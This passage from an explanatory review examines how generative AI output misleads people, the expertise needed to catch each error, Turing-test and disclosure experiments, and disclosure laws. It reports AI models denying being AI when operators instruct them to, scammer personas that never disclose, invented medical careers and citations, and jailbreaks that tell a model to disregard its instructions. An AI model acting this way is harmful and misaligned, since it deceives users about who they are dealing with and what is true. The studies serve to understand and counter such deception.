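# How people are misled by generative AI outputs, and the expertise needed to detect each kind of error

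## How AI output misleads, and what kinds of expertise there are

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video from patterns in large amounts of data. The most familiar kind is the language model, which produces the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts and court cases, and often get a good answer, but sometimes the answer leaves them with a false belief. The belief may be about the subject, the source of a statement or the chatbot itself, and each kind of error takes different knowledge to detect. A doctor, for example, may recognise a dangerous dose but not know whether the chatbot had access to the patient's file.

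In an invented but ordinary case, a man who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks in the chat window on a clinic's website whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The reply reads: "Hi, Dana from the nursing team here. A week of ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril. A 2021 trial found no effect on the kidneys, and I've checked your medication list for other interactions." A reference to the trial appears underneath, with authors, journal and page numbers.

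To act on this reply, the man has to assume that Dana is a person and a nurse, that the medical statement is true, that the trial exists, that the reply describes its findings correctly, and that somebody looked at his medication list. He takes the even tone as a sign that the writer knows this pair of drugs as well as any other. If he forwards the text to his sister, she may wrongly think a person wrote it. If he is careful enough to ask "are you sure?" and gets a yes, he may think he has checked the answer.

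Any of these beliefs can be false while the rest are true. For example, Dana may be a chatbot but give sound advice, and the trial may exist but have found the opposite. There are therefore several kinds of error to distinguish: mistaken identity, mistaken authorship, false facts, bad citations, misjudging how reliable the system is on a subject, false accounts of what it can do or has done, and checks that do not work.

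### How a language model produces text

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, they train a neural net, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its early guesses are random. As the sociologist Harry Collins outlines in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), the training procedure adjusts the connections to make better guesses more likely, and repeats this until performance is good. In the second stage, developers tune the model with human feedback to make it a helpful conversation partner, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024).

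When somebody types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text (a word or part of one), given all the text so far. The software picks one piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If Dana is a chatbot, it produced its whole reply this way, including the page numbers. Some products also search the web or open a file and add what they find to the text the model works from.

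The basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the world. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) describes the result as plausibility replacing verification. The same calculation produces correct and invented references, and they look alike. Collins found this when he asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one did not exist as far as he could tell, and two were altered titles of books by other people. The layout and style gave an innocent reader no reason to question any of them.

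When a person writes, polish is some evidence of care. Slaw's *Deceptive Dynamics of Generative AI*, a column for lawyers, gives the example of a junior's memo, where clean grammar and careful editing show at least that nobody rushed the work. The column also cites psychological research showing that people trust a text more when it is easy to read. Language models write smoothly whether the content is good or bad, so smooth writing no longer helps readers judge the content.

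Tarsney points out that models pick up facts while learning to predict text. A system that is right about common drugs nine times in ten is therefore not getting those nine answers right by luck. Judith Simon, a philosopher of technology at the University of Hamburg, argues in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, that a correct response from generative AI must count as "epistemic luck", which seems too strong. But the tenth answer, which is wrong, reads like the other nine, especially because training tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

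### Misleading without intent

Output is misleading if it leads a user to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it to. Leaving out intent is disputed. Philosophers have traditionally held that to deceive someone is to intend them to believe something you think is false. On that view, somebody at the clinic may have deceived the man by giving a chatbot a nurse's name, but nobody deceived him about the trial, because no person meant him to believe in it.

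Simon's essay for the Blog of the APA gives three reasons for dropping the intent requirement. First, intent affects how much blame someone deserves, but the harm can occur without it. Second, outsiders often cannot tell whether there was intent. Third, a definition without intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible for harm their products may cause.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second reason with the example of a chatbot that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence in a plausible way. It may have mixed evidence available but go along with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or the system may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The user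 sees the same sentence and faces the same risk in all three cases. The paper therefore counts output as deceptive when it systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, and treats the cause of the output as a separate, empirical question.

One objection is that the wider definition blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. Simon grants this, but defends the definition with an analogy from discrimination law. The doctrine of disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, while disparate impact requires only that a practice affects groups differently. The people affected suffer the same either way, but their case is much harder to win under the first doctrine because intention is so difficult to prove in court. Simon wants AI developers to be held to the second standard too, on the ethical premise that those with more power bear more responsibility for what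 they do and fail to do.

The analogy works better for responsibility than for the concept of deception. American employers can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that the job requires it, so even a test based on effects must separate the harms that count from those that don't. Deception without intent needs a similar distinction, because someone who misreads a correct and clearly worded answer has made their own mistake. The word "misleading" avoids some of the difficulty of calling something deceptive without intent, since a badly placed road sign can mislead drivers without anyone thinking it lied.

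Tarsney partly fills this gap by defining a statement as deceptive about a question if it *tends* to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been shown all the publicly available information that bears on the question and has had enough time to think it over. For a yes-or-no question, let p be her confidence before the statement, p′ her confidence after it, and q the confidence she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement misleads if |p′ − q| is greater than |p − q|. Suppose the man starts out 50% confident that ibuprofen is safe for him, and would settle on 40% after an afternoon with the records. Dana's reply raises his confidence to 95%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 55. A statement can also mislead by moving someone too far in the right direction. If he would have settled on 70%, a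 reply that takes him from 50% to 99% widens the gap from 20 points to 29.

Tarsney's test can identify a misleading reply even when every sentence in it is true, such as one that describes one reassuring trial and leaves out three worrying ones. It also needs no theory of what happens inside the model. But the test does not assume that the person reasons well, which has an odd consequence. If someone would still reject a safe vaccine after reading everything, a falsehood that leaves her view unchanged does not count as deceiving her. Tarsney prefers a standard tied to the person's own reflection because otherwise developers or regulators would decide what people ought to believe. For questions such as whether Dana is a nurse or whether a trial exists, his definition and the plainer one about false beliefs nearly always agree, because almost anyone who saw the records would accept what they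 show.

### Four classifications

Several authors have classified these errors, each from a different starting point. Simon sorts them by what the user is wrong about and identifies four deceptions. The user may mistake a chatbot for a human being, credit AI with capacities such as understanding or empathy, believe false content that somebody made with AI (from fictitious references to faked videos), or misunderstand what the software is doing, as when a product that looks like a search engine composes new text instead of retrieving existing text. Simon's 2025 journal article, whose abstract appears in the University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025), uses the same four. The scheme covers pictures and voices as well as writing, and it begins with whether the user is dealing with a person or a machine. However, its third category is so broad that it includes both invented citations and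 cloned voices, and a person who can detect one may be unable to detect the other. The scheme also has no separate category for misplaced confidence.

Shi and colleagues also sort by the object of the deception, but into finer categories. Five objects apply to any misleading output: claims about the world, reports of the model's certainty, explanations of its reasoning, attributions to sources, and statements of what it can do. Two more, promises about future conduct and statements of its goals, apply only where there is evidence that the system pursues an objective. Shi and colleagues cross these objects with three mechanisms: fabrication, omission, and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. Most of Dana's reply fits this grid. The scheme leaves out deepfakes and has no category for the speaker's identity, although undisclosed AI text comes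 under attribution.

Shi and colleagues then compared the grid with 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of models. All 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Published error rates therefore mostly measure how often models make things up, and hardly cover statements that are true but misleading.

The Slaw column has a narrower purpose. It lists five ways in which AI differs from a first-year associate, bright but in need of supervision, which is how lawyers are often told to treat it. AI output can be fabricated. It is fluent even when wrong. It is fickle, failing at tasks a junior would find trivial, and fragile, in that the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. It can also lack faithfulness, which means that the explanation attached to an answer may not reflect what produced it. Fickleness and fragility describe where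 errors turn up rather than what they are about, so they are useful for planning a check. The list doesn't cover mistaken identity, but its readers are lawyers who opened the software themselves and so already know the output came from AI.

Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans (2026) start instead with causes. They count 13 kinds of failure in three groups: three failures of reflexivity (roughly, of a system's grasp of the limits of its own knowledge), four in how models interact with people, and six simple technical mistakes. They see one main cause behind all 13, the source of the information. According to Cardiff Met's summary, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), people learn from family, school and working life when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they do not know, which the researchers call a "classroom sensibility". Models learn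 from internet text and show a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for the answer. A list of causes may help a developer find the fault, but the man with the sore knee sees only the reply and needs to know what kind of knowledge would show him that something is wrong with it.

### Contributory, interactional and meta-expertise

The best-known account of expertise comes from Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as nursing, arguing a case or building a detector. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans trace the idea of interactional expertise to what they call the separation principle, which holds that a community needs both practice and talk to develop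 its understanding, but an individual can gain that understanding through talk alone.

Collins's first example was himself. He was not a physicist, but from the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, and by the end of the decade he was talking technical physics with them. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, director of the American LIGO project, over whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to justify building machines four kilometres long. He writes in Physics World that no expert can have every technical skill a big collaboration needs, and that science would be impossible without people who understand work they cannot do.

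The Cardiff group tested the idea with the imitation game, the forerunner of the Turing test. A judge puts open-ended questions to two hidden people, a full expert and someone with only interactional expertise, and tries to tell which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes the best-known experiment, in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour. The researchers attributed this to the colour-blind people having spent their whole lives surrounded by the talk of those who see colour. Collins and Evans went on to test blind people in 2007, expecting to find a limit to such fluency, and were surprised not to find one. They remain cautious about the strongest version of their claim, that no test in language alone can tell the two kinds of expert apart. A fair trial has to show that those who passed had learned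 only from talk, and that is rare.

If conversation cannot reliably distinguish a practitioner from someone who has only listened well, it is a poor way to judge Dana. A nurse, a nurse's husband, or a program could each discuss kidneys confidently. Collins does not think language models have this kind of human fluency, because he thinks learning from the internet is different from growing up in a community. But someone reading a single reply cannot see that difference.

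Meta-expertise is the ability to judge who or what is expert. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) distinguish several kinds in *Expertise revisited II*. The most common, "ubiquitous discrimination", is the everyday reading of a person's manner, which they consider too unreliable to count in technical matters. "Local discrimination" rests on special knowledge of the people or place involved: residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in northern England distrusted official reassurances because the plant had not been fully open before. "Downward discrimination" requires only a little more knowledge than the speaker has. A protester once argued that genetically modified crops must be radioactive because their developers use radioactive markers, and a listener needs very little science to see the error. "Referred discrimination" applies experience from another field, as when a manager who has dealt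 with one group of scientists knows when to discount the boasts of another.

Another kind of expertise is held only by insiders. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses gravitational-wave physicists who set aside a professionally written fringe paper partly because they had never heard of its author or journal.

Most people assess a chatbot's output using ubiquitous discrimination, the everyday skill of judging a source by its manner, confidence and tidiness. Language models reproduce these qualities well.

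Four more practical kinds of expertise cut across this scheme.

- **Domain expertise** is knowledge of the subject that the output is about. A pharmacist would object to Dana's reply at once, because ibuprofen can blunt the effect of lisinopril and, in some patients, harm the kidneys.
- **AI experience** is familiarity, gained by use, with how AI systems write, behave and fail. A regular user might notice how quickly the reply came, or distrust the ease with which it produced a reference.
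- **Technical knowledge** is an understanding of how a particular product works, what tools it has and what records it keeps. Whoever installed the chat window knows whether it has any connection to patients' medication lists.
- **Source-checking skill** is the ability to find an original source and judge whether it supports the claim. A librarian with no medical training could establish in a few minutes that the journal has no such article on those pages.

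The pharmacist may have no idea about the medication list, and the installer none about ibuprofen.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The man himself probably has none of the four, and his difficulty is an old one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. He asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two supposed experts who disagree, if the novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of further experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

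Arguments are of limited help to a novice judging who knows more, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch the exchange, and if one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. Speed and smoothness, which a chatbot has in nearly every conversation, may also be evidence, though Goldman thinks they are much weaker because a well-coached witness has both.

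Numbers are treacherous as well. A guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they believe whatever the guru believes. In the language of probability, a second expert's agreement supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, given that the first expert already accepts it:

P(B agrees | A agrees, claim true) > P(B agrees | A agrees, claim false)

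Asking the same chatbot twice does badly by this standard, and asking two models trained on largely the same text may not do much better.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies that sell chatbots likewise have an interest in how reliable their products appear.

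Goldman puts the most faith in experts' track records. Non-experts may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. Few people can predict when the next eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but on the day anyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a patient can see whether a treatment worked. Enough of these successes give a novice good reason to believe that someone has expert knowledge, and the novice can then extend some trust to the people whom that expert trains or recommends.

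This reasoning is sound for people, though often hard to carry out. It transfers badly to AI, for the reasons Slaw discusses under fickleness and fragility. A doctor who has been right about ten hard cases is unlikely to fail an easy one, but a language model may, and its past success even at the same task is an uncertain guide to the next attempt. The man on the clinic's website also has only one source, whereas Goldman's novice at least knows from the disagreement that something is in doubt. More generally, it may take expertise to apply the criteria well, because the novice has to know which licence matters or which success was hard.

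### Measures of detection

Four terms are needed to understand a claim that someone can "spot" AI errors. For example, a pharmacist might review a clinic's chatbot replies and flag the ones that look wrong.

- A **false positive** is a sound item that a check flags as faulty: the pharmacist marks a correct reply about paracetamol as an error.
- A **false negative** is a faulty item that a check lets through: the pharmacist approves Dana's reply about ibuprofen.
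- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are of the kind being looked for, before anyone applies a test: 50 of the clinic's 1,000 replies are wrong, so the base rate of error is 5%.
- **Calibration** is the match between how confident somebody is and how often they are right: a well-calibrated pharmacist who is "90% sure" of each of 100 verdicts is right about roughly 90 of them.

The base rate affects how often a flag is correct more than most people expect. Suppose the pharmacist catches 90% of the faulty replies and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. She flags 45 of the 50 faulty replies and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 45 of her 140 flags are correct, or about one in three. If half of the 1,000 replies were faulty, with the same skill she would flag 450 faulty replies and 50 sound ones, and nine in ten of her flags would be correct.

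## Mistaking an AI for a person or a qualified professional

The man with the sore knee believed that Dana was a person and a nurse before he reached the medical advice. Either belief can be false when the other is true. A receptionist who signs as one of the nursing team is a person but has no nursing training, and a chatbot may identify itself as software yet describe years of work on a hospital ward. The evidence on the two mistakes comes from different experiments, and different checks expose them.

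For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 people chosen to represent the British population, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the situations they described involved customer service, and few involved fraud or impersonation. This kind of survey cannot count people who were fooled without ever having doubts.

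### How a Turing test works

The standard experiment on this mistake goes back to a party game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, that figure was a separate forecast, though people often take it for the test's pass mark.

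In the simpler, two-party modern version, the interrogator talks to one "witness" and decides whether it is human. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often interrogators judge real people to be human, because some call nearly everyone human and others suspect everyone. *Who are you?* cites an experiment in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, but recognised real people as human only 66% of the time.

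The three-party version is closer to Turing's game. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knows that there is one of each, and must choose the person. An interrogator who guesses will be right 50% of the time, and the machine wins whenever the interrogator is wrong. Being able to compare the two should make the machine harder to mistake for a person. In this design, interrogators correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

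### Win rates with and without a persona

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Every language model was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human and was given some background on the game and recent news. In the persona condition, the instructions also described a young, introverted character who knows internet culture and uses slang.

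The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and interrogators then chose it over the real person as the human nearly three times in four. They were not just guessing, because they usually identified ELIZA as a machine. A machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. Some even chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might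 have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

More time did not help interrogators. In a repeat with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game, they chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, Llama with the persona 56%, and ELIZA 17%.

### Which questions and reasons were accurate

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of all games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

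The interrogators who were right most often had typed something strange, such as random letters, or had tried a "jailbreak", an attempt to make a model ignore its instructions, typically by telling it to disregard everything it was told before. Few people tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it isn't clear that the methods improved their accuracy. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

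People most often gave writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts, but verdicts were most accurate when based on how the witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on what the witness didn't know. Not knowing something that any AI should know was good evidence that the witness was human.

Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor self-reported frequency of chatbot use consistently predicted participants' accuracy. The study does not rule out that people can learn the skill, because it recruited no specialists, paid no bonus for correct answers and gave no practice with feedback.

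The conversations contained clues that people missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of these transcripts. The human interrogators were right about 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, about 89%. Against machines with a persona, human accuracy fell from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's held steady. But GPTZero was only 59% accurate against ELIZA, which Claude identified every time.

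The man on the clinic's website has a harder task than any of these judges because he sees only one conversation and has no human conversation to compare it with. GPTZero's accuracy dropped to 77% when it had to classify conversations one at a time.

### The Finnish test

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to fail in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Earlier imitation games in the tradition Collins and Evans began had also shown that even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as majority Finns.

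Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026. Each judged one game while answering questions in another. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2, guessed which was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole exchange. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

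The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for the persona. The prompt called for a Finn aged 18 to 35 who answers briefly, hesitates now and then, avoids lists and claims to be human if asked. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models in the American study could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently do both, at least after the researchers asked it for a prompt.

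The measure of success was the identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equal in number. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided:

IR = (17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03

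Over all 178 individual rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, which gives −4/178, or about −0.02.

The model passed under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, because the final ratio did not differ significantly from zero. That rule is easy to satisfy in a small experiment. With 36 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges may have had some real ability that the test was too small to detect. The experiment also did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to confirm that the judges could identify one. The differences between the judges' methods are more informative than the overall score.

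| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Known or presumed traits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |

Judging by language did worse than chance, a statistically strong result (p < 0.001). The score for AI traits is less secure because it rests on 24 rounds, and the paper labels it significant in one table but only a trend in the text (p = 0.059). The categories are also rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the rounds.

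Many of the judges' mistakes came from treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Sixteen judges gave this reason, in 23 rounds altogether, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one round, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other, in more colloquial language, said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge picked the second answer as the human's because it had a missing comma and a spoken verb form.

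These Finnish judges could tell which answer was more colloquial, but they wrongly assumed that the machine would write like a textbook. It had been prompted to write like someone typing on a phone. In earlier imitation games, where one person imitated another, language had been the most reliable clue because outsiders made small slips in the local idiom. The judges relied on the same clue, which works well for detecting human impostors, but the machine doesn't make those slips.

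AI experience is therefore the relevant expertise for this mistake, but hours spent with a chatbot are a poor measure of it. Of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish study, 83% used language models at least monthly. Such users presumably see mostly the polite default style, which tells them little about how the same model writes in character. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found that when people compared written answers by humans and GPT-5, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the AI's answer, but no better when asked to pick the human's. Knowing that a model given a persona can use slang, make typing errors and show moods would have helped the Finnish judges more than another year of ordinary chatbot use.

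### Asking whether it is an AI

People often do not ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, 11% asked for something a machine could not easily do, such as a video call, and 3% tried a jailbreak. Most of the rest did not probe at all. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

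Whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when asked depends heavily on the product and how its operator has set it up. *RealityTest* put direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The share of replies that disclosed being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, with 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for the later GPT-5.1. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did. When the researchers instructed six of the text and speech models that disclosed this most often never to say they were AI, the disclosure rate fell to between 3% and 27%.

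Telling a model to disclose that it is an AI does not reliably override an operator's instruction not to. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) added a line telling models always to disclose when asked, but when the operator's prompt also forbade disclosure, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models a romance scammer's persona and asked them five direct questions, 20 times each. The models never disclosed that they were AI. In the same paper's week-long trial with 22 people, nearly all who grew suspicious of their AI partner eventually accepted it as human, one of them after it said it was typing between work projects.

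A "yes, I'm an AI" is therefore practically conclusive, but a "no" may be very weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that Dana is a chatbot, and that a human would always claim to be human. If the clinic uses a model that admits to being an AI 92% of the time, a reply without an admission raises the probability that Dana is human to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08), or about 93%. If the operator has suppressed disclosure to 5%, the same reply raises it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51%. The man cannot tell which case applies to him.

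Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to say they are AI whenever a user asks directly, even if the operator instructs them not to. Operators can leave an AI label out of a chat window, and a phone call can't display one. Disclosure on request also lets people enjoy role-play without constant reminders. The researchers concede that it doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice pleading for ransom.

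Their proposal treats questions about roles differently. A model may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" because it can tutor. That seems reasonable for tutoring, which usually requires no licence. But "nurse" also describes a legal status and professional training, which software doesn't have.

### Invented training

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested what models say about where their expertise comes from. The study used 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six conditions. In four conditions, Diep gave the model the career of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician. In the two control conditions, the model had either no instructions or a plain description of itself as an AI assistant. In each conversation, Diep asked the same four questions about knowledge and its limits, starting with how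 the model had acquired its knowledge. Each model had 50 conversations per condition, which produced 19,200 answers in total.

In the control conditions, 99.8% to 99.9% of answers included some acknowledgment that an AI was speaking, compared with 36.2% when the model had a professional persona. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon, and for the neurosurgeon it was only 3.8% on the opening question. One model's answers included a false career history of medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. The model also acknowledged uncertainty and limits in the same conversation, so a reader who looks only for overconfidence could easily miss the false history.

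Average disclosure rates for individual models under the professional personas ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models did not consistently disclose more often.

A second experiment kept the neurosurgeon role and changed one line of the prompt. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6% when the new line told the model to be truthful about what it was if anyone asked, so the models could evidently keep the role and still disclose that they were AI. A general instruction to put honesty first raised disclosure only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the truthfulness instruction varied by model: one disclosed 8 percentage points less often with it, while another disclosed 89.5 points more often.

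Diep never asked the models outright whether they were AIs, so the 36.2% measures only how often they brought it up while explaining their expertise. In some of the other cases, the model might have admitted it if asked. Diep used only one wording for each persona. The neurosurgeon's prompt included renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, while the adviser's included helping hundreds of clients, so the gap between them may be due to the wording and not the profession. The prompts also assigned the human careers, and the models filled in the details.

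Some of the 36.2% of answers counted as disclosure may still contain false credentials, because an answer counted if it mentioned being an AI anywhere, even if it went on speaking as a surgeon.

Anyone who knows they are talking to a language model can immediately reject its claim to have completed a medical residency. Others need to check the credential, because speaking fluently about kidney disease is poor evidence of medical training.

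A public register is better evidence, and many countries publish one for licensed nurses, doctors and lawyers. The man could ask for Dana's full name and licence number and look them up on the regulator's site. A match would show only that such a nurse exists. Anyone can use a real nurse's name, so he would also need to ring the clinic, on a number he found elsewhere, and ask whether that nurse is answering the chat. He needs to know how to check sources and be willing to interrupt a conversation that seems to be going well, but he doesn't need medical knowledge.

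### What the law requires

Some laws now make the operator or developer responsible for disclosing that a system is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act judges obviousness from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed and observant person, which leaves room for argument when so many people in the experiments guessed wrong.

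California has several narrower rules. Its BOT Act, in force since July 2019, forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, so it probably doesn't cover free advice about a painkiller. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a relationship. Operators must clearly notify users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and users harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service.

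Assembly Bill 489, which took effect on the same day, prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It lets the state's professional licensing boards act against the companies that develop or deploy such products. If Dana is a chatbot and the clinic is in California, a board would ask about the phrase "from the nursing team", even if the advice on ibuprofen had been correct.

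Gausen and colleagues criticize the AI Act and the BOT Act for giving little guidance on how to reliably disclose during a conversation that the user is talking to an AI. A notice in small type at the edge of the window may satisfy a rule even if the user doesn't see it. Fraudsters will leave the notice out altogether, and their victims have the most to lose from mistaking an AI for a person.

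## Judging whether a text, picture or voice was made by AI

If the man with the sore knee forwards Dana's reply to his sister, she cannot question Dana as he could. She can judge only from the words whether a person or a language model wrote them, and she probably won't think to do so.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested how often people wonder whether AI wrote a message. In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thank-you note or a job applicant's cover letter. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex wrote the email alone, another that a chatbot wrote it, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group heard nothing about AI, as in ordinary life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined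 the ratings into a standardised score.

Alex scored 0.39 as the known author and −0.94 as a known chatbot user. The group that heard nothing gave 0.43, so they judged Alex as if every word were Alex's own. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to somebody in the previous two weeks. The group told that it could be either gave 0.13. If a doubtful reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones, that score implies how likely they thought AI authorship was:

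p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.20

Even with the possibility in front of them, they put it at about one in five.

Some readers suspect unprompted that a text was made by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestsellers three stars or fewer, and 4.4% of them suggested that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. The topic may have made readers think of AI, or these books may contain more AI text. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing.

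### Cues that mislead readers

Readers who ask whether a text was written by AI usually look at its style. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected written reasons for such judgments from four people who did not use language models for writing. These readers suspected AI whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human writers made more mistakes.

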